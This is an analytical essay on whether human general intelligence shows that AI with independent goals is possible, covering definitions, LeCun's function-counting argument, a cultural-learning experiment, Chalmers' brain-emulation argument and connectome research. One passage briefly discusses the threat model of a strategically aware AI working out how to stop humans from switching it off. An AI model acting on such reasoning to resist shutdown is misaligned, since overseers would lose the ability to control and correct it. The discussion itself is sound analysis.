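# Is human general intelligence evidence that independent general AI with its own goals is possible?

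## The argument from human intelligence and the terms it uses

Humans can learn and solve problems in a wide range of fields, including fields that did not exist when their ancestors evolved, and they pursue goals that nobody assigned to them. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this as evidence about machines. They usually argue, in brief, that because humans exist, an independent AI with its own goals is possible. Some go further and expect any machine with intelligence as broad as a human's to have such goals.

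In Hassabis and Manyika's published conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company Google DeepMind, calls the human brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible. He was talking only about intelligence, not about goals or independence. Much of the problem with the short form of the argument is that it adds both without justifying them.

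As of December 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of the research there. So nobody needs the human example to show that machines can be competent. What it shows about breadth, independence and goals is less clear, because the short form packs together four claims:

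- The physical possibility claim: a physical system can have general intelligence.
- The buildability claim: people can build such a system with means they have or could acquire.
- The own-goals claim: a built general intelligence can have goals of its own.
- The implication claim: general intelligence brings goals of its own with it, necessarily or by strong tendency.

A person can hold some of these claims and reject others. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects buildability. It argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible, not just difficult, because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that engineers would have to model. The existence of human intelligence is consistent with that thesis. An engineer who expects AI to remain a capable tool accepts buildability but rejects the implication claim, and may well grant that someone could give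 a machine its own goals if they tried.

### What one example proves

Whatever exists is possible, so if people are physical systems with general intelligence, the physical possibility claim follows. What else follows depends on the kind of possibility in question.

A thing is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. Travel faster than light is logically possible, but known physics rules it out. Feasibility by known methods is a much narrower matter. The Sun is physically possible, since it exists, but nobody knows how to build one. The buildability claim requires a little less than feasibility by known methods, because it also counts methods that people could acquire, but it requires far more than existence. One example also does not show that a thing is common or necessary. A single black swan proves that swans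 can be black, but does not show how many are or that they must be.

The standard comparison is with flight. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, wrote that birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility before our culture mastered it", and that the natural examples of intelligence should likewise give engineers great confidence. He was right about possibility. But people had watched birds fly since antiquity, and they could not have predicted from this that the aeroplane would arrive in 1903 rather than in some other century.

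Moravec, a roboticist, knew that the example was not enough and thought that the missing ingredient was power. He argued that flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power, as Langley's steam-powered aircraft had shown, and that with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. He then estimated how much computing power AI lacked. By his estimate, the human visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, each on an image of a million pixels. The PDP-10, the standard research computer of the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation. It was therefore too slow by a factor of 1.6 million, which he reduced to about 100,000 to allow for the greater versatility of a general-purpose computer. He believed that electronics could close a millionfold gap in ten years, and he hoped for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade", but AI did not reach it in the 1980s.

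*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note preserved in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects to an earlier paper by Moravec. It argues that there was no guarantee the AI ideas of the day would reach human level even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. It also suggests that existing computers would probably be powerful enough if they were programmed well enough. Moravec and his critic both believed in machine intelligence but disagreed about whether hardware or ideas were missing, and the example of the human brain could not have settled that disagreement.

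Not understanding how a natural example works is also a poor guide to whether engineers can reproduce its ability. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* includes a dialogue in which a sceptic complains that nobody understands how birds soar long distances without flapping, or how they steer without crashing. Engineers built aeroplanes without a full account of birds, using rigid wings for lift and an engine for thrust, where a bird gets both from flapping. An aeroplane can fly but has no feathers, hunger or urge to migrate. This is the part of the comparison that matters most for goals, because birds showed that flight was possible but not which of their other traits a flying machine would share.

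*The limits of the existence proof argument for general intelligence*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, raises the more basic objection that a thing's existence does not prove it could have come about in any other way, least of all as a computer program. It points out that computers cannot perfectly simulate even a double pendulum, a pendulum hung from another pendulum, because its motion is chaotic. A commenter replied that this proves too much, since people do not normally assume that simulations fail until someone shows otherwise. The objection is logically correct, since the existence of brains does not entail that software could do what they do. The pendulum example is less convincing. A simulated pendulum soon drifts away from the particular real one it copied, but it still swings as double pendulums do, and a machine with general intelligence would not have to match any one person's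 brain moment by moment.

### How much one example counts as evidence

Evidence can fall well short of proof and still be worth having. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis, as against some rival, if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when the rival is. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(observation, if the rival is true)

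The odds one should give the hypothesis after the observation are the odds one gave it before, multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, so the observation is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

The strict form of the implication claim is that every general intelligence has goals of its own. Suppose someone gives it a probability of 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the rival hypothesis is that only half of all possible kinds of general intelligence have such goals. The probability of observing that the human kind has them is 1 under the implication claim and 0.5 under the rival. The observation therefore doubles the odds to 2 to 4, which raises the probability modestly, from 20 to about 33 per cent. It would be a mistake to double the odds again for each of the eight billion people alive, because they all inherited their kind of mind from common ancestors.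 Once one person is known to have goals, the others add almost no evidence.

The answer also depends heavily on the choice of rival hypothesis. Suppose the rival is that evolution gives goals to any animal that survives, whatever its intelligence, and that a general intelligence with some other origin might have none. Humans would then be certain to have goals under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the human case doesn't favour either one. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a similar weakness in the argument that intelligence must be fairly easy to produce because blind evolution produced it. The argument is weak because every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens.

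The calculation is very different for the claim that a physical system can have general intelligence. If people are physical systems, one generally intelligent person is enough to refute the rival claim that no physical system can have it, because the probability of observing such a person would be zero if that claim were true.

### General intelligence, with and without goals in the definition

Whether general intelligence involves goals can depend only on how a writer defines it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared definitions by psychologists and other experts, looked for what they had in common, and concluded that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. The definition has been influential, though *On the universal definition of intelligence*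 (2026) presents it as one of several competing attempts.

In Legg and Hutter's formal scheme, an agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In their simplest example, the Two Coins Game, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads, keeping the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess.

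So the definition includes goals, but the environment sets them by fixing what earns reward. The agent, which Legg and Hutter write as π, is just a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything that has happened so far. They place no restriction on how it works inside, and they allow as an example an algorithm that prints the digits of √e. Such an algorithm would collect little reward in most environments, but it qualifies as an agent, and nothing in it resembles wanting. They also concede that something might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective at all, but set the case aside because nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. That is sensible for designing a measurement but not for finding out whether general intelligence comes with goals, because the definition has already excluded the systems that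 would show it does not.

Other definitions leave goals out. Legg and Hutter quote a statement signed by 52 experts that lists abilities such as reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. They see no conflict, because these abilities let people achieve goals. That is true, but an ability that would help with almost any goal can also go unused, or be used for someone else's goals.

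Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are split in the same way. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) found no agreed definition and traced the differences to disagreements about what is worth building. They quote OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under that definition, a system that does nothing until asked is not AGI, however capable it is. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he explained that "general" means able to learn across any domain.

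The implication claim is worth arguing about only if the definition of general intelligence does not settle it in advance. General intelligence here therefore means the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of fields, including unfamiliar ones. AGI means a built system that has this ability at about the human level or above, whether or not it has goals.

### Independence, and whose goals they are

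"Independent" has at least three meanings in these discussions. Most often it means that a system chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step instruction. It can also mean that the system is self-sufficient, able to secure its own energy and repairs, or that it is outside human control. A prisoner is independent in the first sense within his cell, but he relies on other people for food and remains under their control. A computer worm may keep spreading after its author can no longer stop it, though it only follows a fixed program. An AI agent that works alone for a day still runs in a data centre that people supply with electricity and can switch off.

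Escaping control on purpose would take a further ability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the term "strategic awareness" for having a model of the world good enough to plan with and to predict the effects of gaining power over people and the environment. A system with this awareness could work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. The paper treats this as separate from advanced capability and from planning, so a system could have either of those without strategic awareness.

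In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Each can be high while another is low. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is extremely competent at that one task but takes no actions in the world. A robot vacuum cleaner works without direction but has little generality or intelligence. The chat assistants of early 2025 were broad and fairly competent, but mostly acted only when prompted. In March 2025, Aguirre considered the combination of all three at a high level unique to humans. AI agents have since come considerably closer to it.

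Goals, which are not on Aguirre's list of three, need their own distinctions. A design objective is whatever evolution, training or a builder has made a system good at, whether or not the system itself aims at it. An assigned goal is one that a system pursues because someone gave it the task. A system's own goal guides its choices and is not merely its current instruction, though philosophers disagree about what more is required. All three apply to an office worker. Natural selection shaped her ancestors to leave descendants, which she may not want to do. Her manager has assigned her a report due on Friday. Her own goal is a promotion, which she will still want after she finishes the report and moves on to another task. She may want the promotion for its own sake, which makes it a final goal, or for the salary, which makes it an instrumental one.

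Behaviour alone can be misleading evidence of agency. A fire spreads, gets round obstacles and tends quite reliably towards the same result, so the researcher Katja Grace often uses fires as an example of something that meets many proposed definitions of agency without being an agent. AI systems vary in how closely their goals match their training objectives. Aguirre points out that a Go program's goal, winning, is also what its developers trained it to do, whereas ChatGPT's developers trained it partly to predict text and partly to be a helpful assistant, and the user supplies the goal of each task. An agent could work on such a task skilfully and unsupervised for a week and still be pursuing only what somebody had asked for.

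Aguirre calls the idea that AI cannot have its own goals "absolute nonsense". He says that examples are easy to generate, and that users rarely see them in current models because developers train such goals out, though they could just as easily train them in. If he is right, the own-goals claim is true. The strict implication claim would then be doubtful, since a general system whose developers had successfully trained out its own goals would be a counterexample. A weaker version might still hold. Aguirre distinguishes "agency", acting in pursuit of goals, from "self-direction", developing goals with an internal drive, and he expects self-direction to emerge in complex agents that have abstract goals to work towards. He also writes that the superhuman general AI companies are now pursuing would "by its very nature" have goals and agency beyond our own. But autonomy is part of what he means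 by full AGI, and he recommends building Tool AI instead, meaning powerful systems that lack the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. That recommendation only makes sense if broad competence can exist without the independence that accompanies it in humans.

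## Whether human intelligence is general, and how independent it is

Any argument from people to machines assumes that people are themselves examples of independent general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, disagrees that they are general. On The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (15 December 2025), he said that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves. Later that month, Demis Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* gives both men's remarks at length. LeCun then argued his side in a paper with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

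### LeCun's count of possible functions

LeCun had made the case more mathematically in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose each fibre is either active or inactive, so that each eye sends the brain a million bits at a time, and the brain has to recognise certain patterns in them. A rule that answers yes or no to every possible pattern is a Boolean function. LeCun said that the visual cortex (the part of the brain that processes sight) could compute only a tiny fraction of all such functions.

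He put the total at two to the power of one million, but that is the number of input patterns. A function can answer yes or no to each pattern separately, so the number of functions is much larger:

n inputs → 2ⁿ patterns → 2^(2ⁿ) functions

The slip made LeCun's case look far weaker than it is. Two inputs give 4 patterns and 16 functions, three give 8 patterns and 256 functions, and ten give 1,024 patterns and about 10³⁰⁸ functions. A million inputs give 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, and 2^(2^1,000,000) functions, a number with more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

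The share of all possible functions that human brains can compute is also easy to bound. Suppose, generously, that 10¹⁸ bits are enough to describe a brain completely, down to the strength of every connection. There are then at most 2^(10¹⁸) different brains, which together can compute at most that many functions, a negligible share of the total. LeCun's conclusion is therefore correct, but it would also hold for a computer with 10⁸⁰ bits of memory, roughly one for each atom in the observable universe. Nothing that could physically exist can be general over all functions, so this limit is not specific to people. Almost all of the possible functions also have no pattern, so the only way to describe one would be to list its answers.

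In the interview, LeCun also imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive all the information, but signals from neighbouring points in the world would arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mainly to others nearby. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. This is a thought experiment, but he is probably right, and if so, the visual cortex depends on an assumption about the world built into its wiring.

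An adult could still solve the same puzzle by reasoning. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so someone with a computer and a long recording of the million signals could work out which fibres belong side by side and reconstruct the picture. People can reason about far more than their senses evolved to handle, though in this case they would need a computer, which other people invented.

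### Why breadth over real tasks is enough

Goldfeder and colleagues support the same conclusion with Wolpert and Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem, which establishes that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. For example, suppose a rule gives a yes or no for each of eight patterns, and a learner has seen the answers for seven. Two of the 256 possible rules fit those answers, one giving yes for the eighth pattern and the other giving no. If all the rules are equally likely, no learner can do better than a coin toss. To beat chance, a learner has to assume that some rules are more likely than others, which will make it worse at problems where that assumption is false.

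But real problems are not drawn at random from all possible rules. Objects tend to persist, nearby points tend to look alike, and what worked yesterday often works today. A learner that assumes these regularities can do well at an enormous variety of real tasks. It will fail at tasks without patterns, but people rarely need to do those. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. He distinguishes universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter set out to measure and which covers every computable environment, from general intelligence, which does not have to. The argument from humans depends only on their being able to handle a broad range of real-world tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

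Hassabis then claimed more than he needed. He wrote that a general system can "in theory, in the Turing Machine sense" learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so what they could do without those limits is irrelevant. That seems right, and the standard is also too easy to meet. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory and time could run any learning program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent.

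Hassabis had a stronger argument about chess. LeCun had said that people "suck" at it because they cannot remember enough branches of the tree of possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him easily. Hassabis answered that the amazing thing is that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. The word "general" refers to this breadth in what people have invented and learned, whereas Carlsen's inferiority to computers is evidence only about the level of human ability in one game.

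LeCun's side still has a reasonable worry about blind spots, because people judge their own generality by lists of tasks they drew up themselves, and they may leave out whatever they cannot imagine. In the AI Podcast interview, LeCun used the example of a gas. People describe it by its pressure and temperature and treat the detailed motion of its molecules as heat, but that motion could have structure that human brains are not wired to perceive. People did find out about molecules, and about echolocation in bats, without being able to perceive either. This partly answers the worry, but nobody can say how much people have missed. It is safer to call human intelligence wide compared with that of other animals than compared with everything there is to know.

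That is enough for the physical possibility claim, and the dispute has little bearing on the buildability claim. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to beat people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that they cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. Most people would call such a system AGI. They do object that a system with finite energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. This is a good argument against a machine that must master every task in advance, but a machine that learns each task when it comes up, as people do, does not have to spend energy on the others.

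### What people get from each other

People can act without step-by-step instruction, but they depend heavily on others. The person who uses a computer to unscramble the optic nerve's signals relies on the people who developed electronics and statistics, and on those who taught her to read.

In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) measured how much difference other people make by having 300 students play a computer game for 45 minutes, in which they tried to build a virtual totem pole. Players began with six basic resources and could combine up to four items at a time, which allowed 209 combinations at the start. Most combinations produced nothing, but a few produced a new item that could be used in later combinations. For example, two refined stones made a stone tool, and a stone tool with a bough and a string made a hand axe, which could cut logs for the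 pole. Making even the simplest log took at least eight inventions.

Some students played alone, and others played in groups. Group members could not talk, but they could look up what their groupmates had made and, in most groups, how they had made it. The researchers also ran bots that tried combinations at random, either alone or with access to each other's discoveries.

| Players | Built a totem pole | Mean score |
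|---|---|---|
| Bots alone | 0% | 51 |
| Bots in groups of six | 0.004% | 99 |
| People alone | 18% | 181 |
| People in groups of six who saw others' items but not how to make them | 65% | 654 |
| People in groups of three with full information | 70% | 774 |
| People in groups of six, linked in pairs that kept changing | 100% | 1,275 |
| People in groups of six with full information | 87% | 1,461 |

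The best of the 60 people who played alone scored 1,250, and 70 per cent of the people in fully informed groups of six did at least as well. Reasoning mattered too, since people alone scored nearly twice as much as groups of bots. Sharing knowledge roughly doubled the bots' score, and replacing a lone bot with a lone person multiplied the score by about 3.5. If the two effects had multiplied, groups of six people would have scored about 350, but they scored four times that. Reasoning and shared knowledge each make the other more useful, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of human problem-solving comes from culture.

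The comparison has faults that could make people seem more or less dependent on others than they are. Six people can try far more combinations in 45 minutes than one person can, and the experiment did not test how far one person would get with six times as long. But the people who played alone had grown up among other people and already knew what string and axes were for, so the experiment leaves out most of what culture had given them. Derex and Boyd also expect people to have a smaller advantage over bots in tasks where it is hard to see why each step works, such as making a kayak.

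Preparing bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, is a real task of that kind. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* takes the example from Joseph Henrich. Long soaking and toasting make the root edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. A cook who trusted only her own experience could reasonably skip some of the work. She is safer following tradition, even though she may not be able to explain it. The paper argues that many people of fairly modest intelligence, inventing and selecting over generations, can produce things far more sophisticated than any one genius could. Even objects as simple as the paper clip and the dinner fork came after a series of worse designs.

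*The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that hunter-gatherers developed a "network memory", in which different people specialise in different parts of what the group knows, so no one has to know all of it.

### One brain or a whole society

This leaves it unclear whether the human example is a single person or humanity as a whole. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that most AI benchmarks test a single system working alone, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares machines with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Writers can switch between these standards without noticing. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes Hassabis as saying in January 2026 that his definition of AGI includes Einstein's ability to come up with general relativity, Picasso's or Mozart's ability to create a new genre, and the physical skills of elite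 athletes. His reason was that human brains have done these things. No single person has done them all, however, so no individual human has met this definition of general intelligence.

If the example is a single person, the standard for general intelligence is lower and people meet it. An ordinary adult can learn to cook, drive, keep accounts and settle a quarrel, and she has goals of her own. But she learned most of what she knows from others. A machine that learns from human writing similarly depends on others, so this dependence doesn't show that it is less general than a person. It can also learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

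Writing does leave things out. In the totem game, people who could see what others had made, but not how, did much better than people playing alone, yet none beat the best solitary player. A machine that learns from finished products could have a similar problem. But recipes, proofs and computer code record methods, and a machine that can practise may be able to work out some of the steps that nobody wrote down.

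If the example is a society, the breadth is much greater, but it is unclear whose goals go with it. Farmers, surgeons and physicists can together solve a very wide range of problems without agreeing on a common purpose. The machine equivalent could be a single agent or many coordinated services with no overall goal. A society gives little support to the implication claim because its breadth does not depend on one set of goals.

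The two readings also differ on independence. Humanity as a whole feeds itself, and nobody above it could switch it off, while almost every individual depends on other people for food and tools. Neither a person nor a society is an example of one agent that has expert ability in every field, pursues a single set of goals and needs no help from anyone. A machine like that would combine the breadth and self-sufficiency of a society with the unity of a person.

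## Whether what a brain does could be done by a machine

A single ordinary person would be example enough if someone could copy her brain into a machine. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, builds an argument on that prospect. To emulate a brain, in his sense, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce the person's approximate patterns of behaviour. His emulation argument has three premises:

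1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He concludes that such a system will exist by then unless something, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to pursue the project, stops people from using their capacity. The second premise is a version of the buildability claim, and the other two concern whether a built system could be generally intelligent. Chalmers also argues separately from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence.

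### The brain as a machine

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. The definition doesn't require a designer or a computer. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception.

The most thorough way to deny the premise is a strong form of dualism, going back to Descartes, in which a nonphysical mind acts on the brain. If that were true, some neurons would fire when physical causes alone would not have made them fire. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this one. A milder dualist can hold that experience is nonphysical and still accept the premise, by accepting that the physical brain accounts for behaviour. Chalmers adds that engineers might be able to emulate even a nonphysical influence, though this is not obvious,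 and he does not consider the matter entirely settled. If strong dualism were true, the physical possibility claim would also lose its best support, because people would no longer be examples of purely physical systems with general intelligence.

J. R. Lucas denied the premise in 1961, using a theorem Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, a statement G that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. If the system proved G, then G would be false and the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which makes G true. Lucas argued that every computer is such a system and that a person can see that its G is true even though the computer cannot prove it, so people are more than machines.

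But the person can see only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the computer can prove that too. To know that G is true, she would have to know that the system is consistent, and she would have no way to check this if it were complicated enough to reproduce her own thinking. She also holds some contradictory beliefs, as everyone does, so a system that captured her reasoning might well be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to it. In any case, an emulation would follow exact rules about neurons, not about arithmetic, so it could guess, make mistakes or become convinced of G just as she could.

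### Whether a computer could do the copying

Chalmers supports the second premise partly by claiming that a simulation can follow the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes. This is close to the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer, given enough time and memory, can compute any physical process. The original thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in the 1930s, was only about what a person could calculate by following a fixed method with pencil and paper. If nature contained a process that no such method could calculate, the physical thesis would be false, but the original could still be true.

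Nobody has found a physical process that a computer could not simulate. An ordinary computer can simulate even a quantum computer, though in some cases much more slowly. But nobody has proved that every physical process can be simulated, and even if it can, the simulation might take too much computing to be practical. Simulating every particle in a brain would be far beyond any computer that people could build, so emulating a brain is practical only if the emulation can leave out most of the detail. There is some reason to think it can. Molecules in the brain jostle at random, and synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other) often fail to transmit, yet people think fairly reliably. Their intelligence therefore cannot depend on the exact value of every physical quantity.

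The mathematician Roger Penrose believes that the brain does something no computer could. Like Lucas, he appeals to Gödel, and he suggests that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that Penrose still takes the brain to be a mechanism. If the brain uses an uncomputable process, engineers could in principle build something else that uses it, just as they can build lasers even though a program that simulates a laser produces no light. The failure of the physical Church–Turing thesis would therefore rule out a mind made purely of software, but not other kinds of artificial mind. It would make the buildability claim harder to defend, since engineers would have to discover and master new physics.

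Hubert Dreyfus objected in 1972 that human skill does not consist in following rules. An experienced driver, for example, does not consult a list of principles before braking. Chalmers answers that the brain could still be a mechanism of some other kind, such as a network of simple units with adjustable connections. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks of this kind. They acquire their skills as training adjusts the strengths of their connections, and no programmer writes down the rules. Dreyfus's objection was a good one against the programs of his day, but it does not apply to these systems.

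### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

*Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that mathematics cannot model what AI engineers would need to model. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the same argument in an earlier book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and Rapaport (2024) lays out its steps in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. Landgrebe and Smith argue that engineering human-level intelligence requires emulating the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which in turn requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave. But the brain is a complex system, which means, among other things, that averages over time and space lose information about it and that its next state depends on more than the last step or two. They hold that no model can predict such a system well enough, so AGI is impossible.

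Rapaport, who works on AI at the same university as Smith, rejects the first step. He argues that most AI researchers want a machine that can do what people do, by whatever means, rather than one that emulates a brain, and that it only has to perform somewhere within the range of human ability. He also doubts that anyone needs such accurate models. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers have never had it, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough.

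These objections are strong, and recent developments have made them stronger. Nobody emulated a brain to build the AI agents that now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Landgrebe and Smith also treat mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for AGI, and argue that no adequate sample of language exists for a machine to learn from. Language models now hold long conversations after learning from samples of text. Either these models have mastered language, or Landgrebe and Smith meant something other than fluent conversation by "mastery".

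Rapaport's other complaint is less convincing. He points out that Landgrebe and Smith's book repeatedly says "existing" or "known" mathematics, and concludes that it establishes only a practical impossibility, not a logical one. A permanent practical impossibility would still defeat the buildability claim, but Rapaport does show that Landgrebe and Smith have given no reason to expect this one to be permanent.

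Their argument is stronger against emulation itself, which does need a model of the brain, but accurate prediction is too strict a standard even there. Some drift from the original wouldn't matter, as with the simulated double pendulum. A different breakfast would have changed the original person's thoughts that day, but she would still have been recognisably herself.

### Behaviour without understanding

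The third premise is nearly true by definition, because an emulation reproduces human patterns of behaviour and Chalmers counts anything that does so as AI. John Searle and Ned Block object that the behaviour could occur without a mind.

In a thought experiment Searle published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. His written answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle considered the reply that a program might imitate the brain neuron by neuron. He imagined the man operating water pipes and valves arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker, and argued that there would still be no understanding. A year later, Block imagined a machine that talks like a person but only looks up its replies, with a sensible one stored for every possible conversation up to a certain length.

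Nothing in Block's machine corresponds to the workings of a brain, so it is not an emulation. Nobody could build it either, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of just twenty words, far too many to store. The example shows that behaviour alone cannot prove intelligence in every conceivable case, but any real machine with such a range of behaviour would have to work out most of its answers.

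Searle's pipe example is harder to dismiss. Chalmers holds that a system with the brain's internal computational structure, and not only its outputs, would also have its understanding and consciousness. But he does not rely on this claim in his emulation argument, where he measures intelligence only by behaviour and the disposition to behave. By that measure, which is sufficient for general intelligence, pipes that could learn law and then chemistry would be generally intelligent even if they lacked understanding and consciousness.

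Emulating a brain may not be enough to give a machine goals. Someone who agrees with Searle, or who thinks that only living things have goals, could accept that an emulation is generally intelligent but deny that it really wants anything. Searle thought that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think, but that running a program was not enough to give it those powers.

### What a copied person would want

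Suppose the premises hold and someone emulates the office worker who wants a promotion. The emulation starts with her memories, her opinion of her manager and her wish to be promoted. Nobody assigned it that wish, which persists from one task to the next. The emulation is a built system with general intelligence, and it has goals of its own in whatever sense she does, unless Searle is right that running a program leaves something out. This is the most direct argument from the human case to the claim that AI can have its own goals, and it does not depend on a theory of where goals come from.

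The route requires a real emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which need only match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentioned, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. Likewise, a model trained on the office worker's diary might write movingly about the promotion, but that would be weak evidence that it would act to get one.

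Copying only the brain might also fail to reproduce some of a person's aims. Hunger and tiredness depend on signals from the body, and Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones among the things a faithful emulation may need. They also note that current models largely omit neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole circuits respond. A crude emulation could perhaps lose some of a person's motivations while keeping much of her knowledge.

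None of this supports the implication claim. An emulation would have the office worker's ambition because the process copies everything, including her accent and her fear of spiders. Finding these traits in the copy would not show that her intelligence needed any of them.

Brain emulation is also no evidence about AI built in other ways. A model trained on text is not a copy of anybody's brain, so it does not inherit any one person's aims. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes an early hope that emulation would make AI safer, because AI with thought and behaviour transferred directly from human brains might act more in line with human values. According to the essay, this is less certain now because AI is developing so fast by other methods.

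### How far brain emulation has got by 2026

To map a nervous system, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. AI then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the errors. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced the completed map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, in *A connectomics milestone*. The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest so far by number of neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many. The largest human sample mapped in similar detail is about a cubic millimetre. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons by 2025.

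A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses join them, but not how strong each synapse is or how each cell responds. Researchers have still had surprising success by guessing the rest. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of a fly's brain. Every simulated neuron followed the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total reached a threshold. When the researchers stimulated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired every time. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations.

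The model was then used to predict which of 106 types of neuron would trigger the movement in living flies. It picked 11, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 it ruled out, 4 also triggered the movement. Its predictions were therefore about 95 per cent accurate, but always answering "no" would have been 87 per cent accurate. The better evidence is that it found 10 of the 14 types that worked, with only one false alarm.

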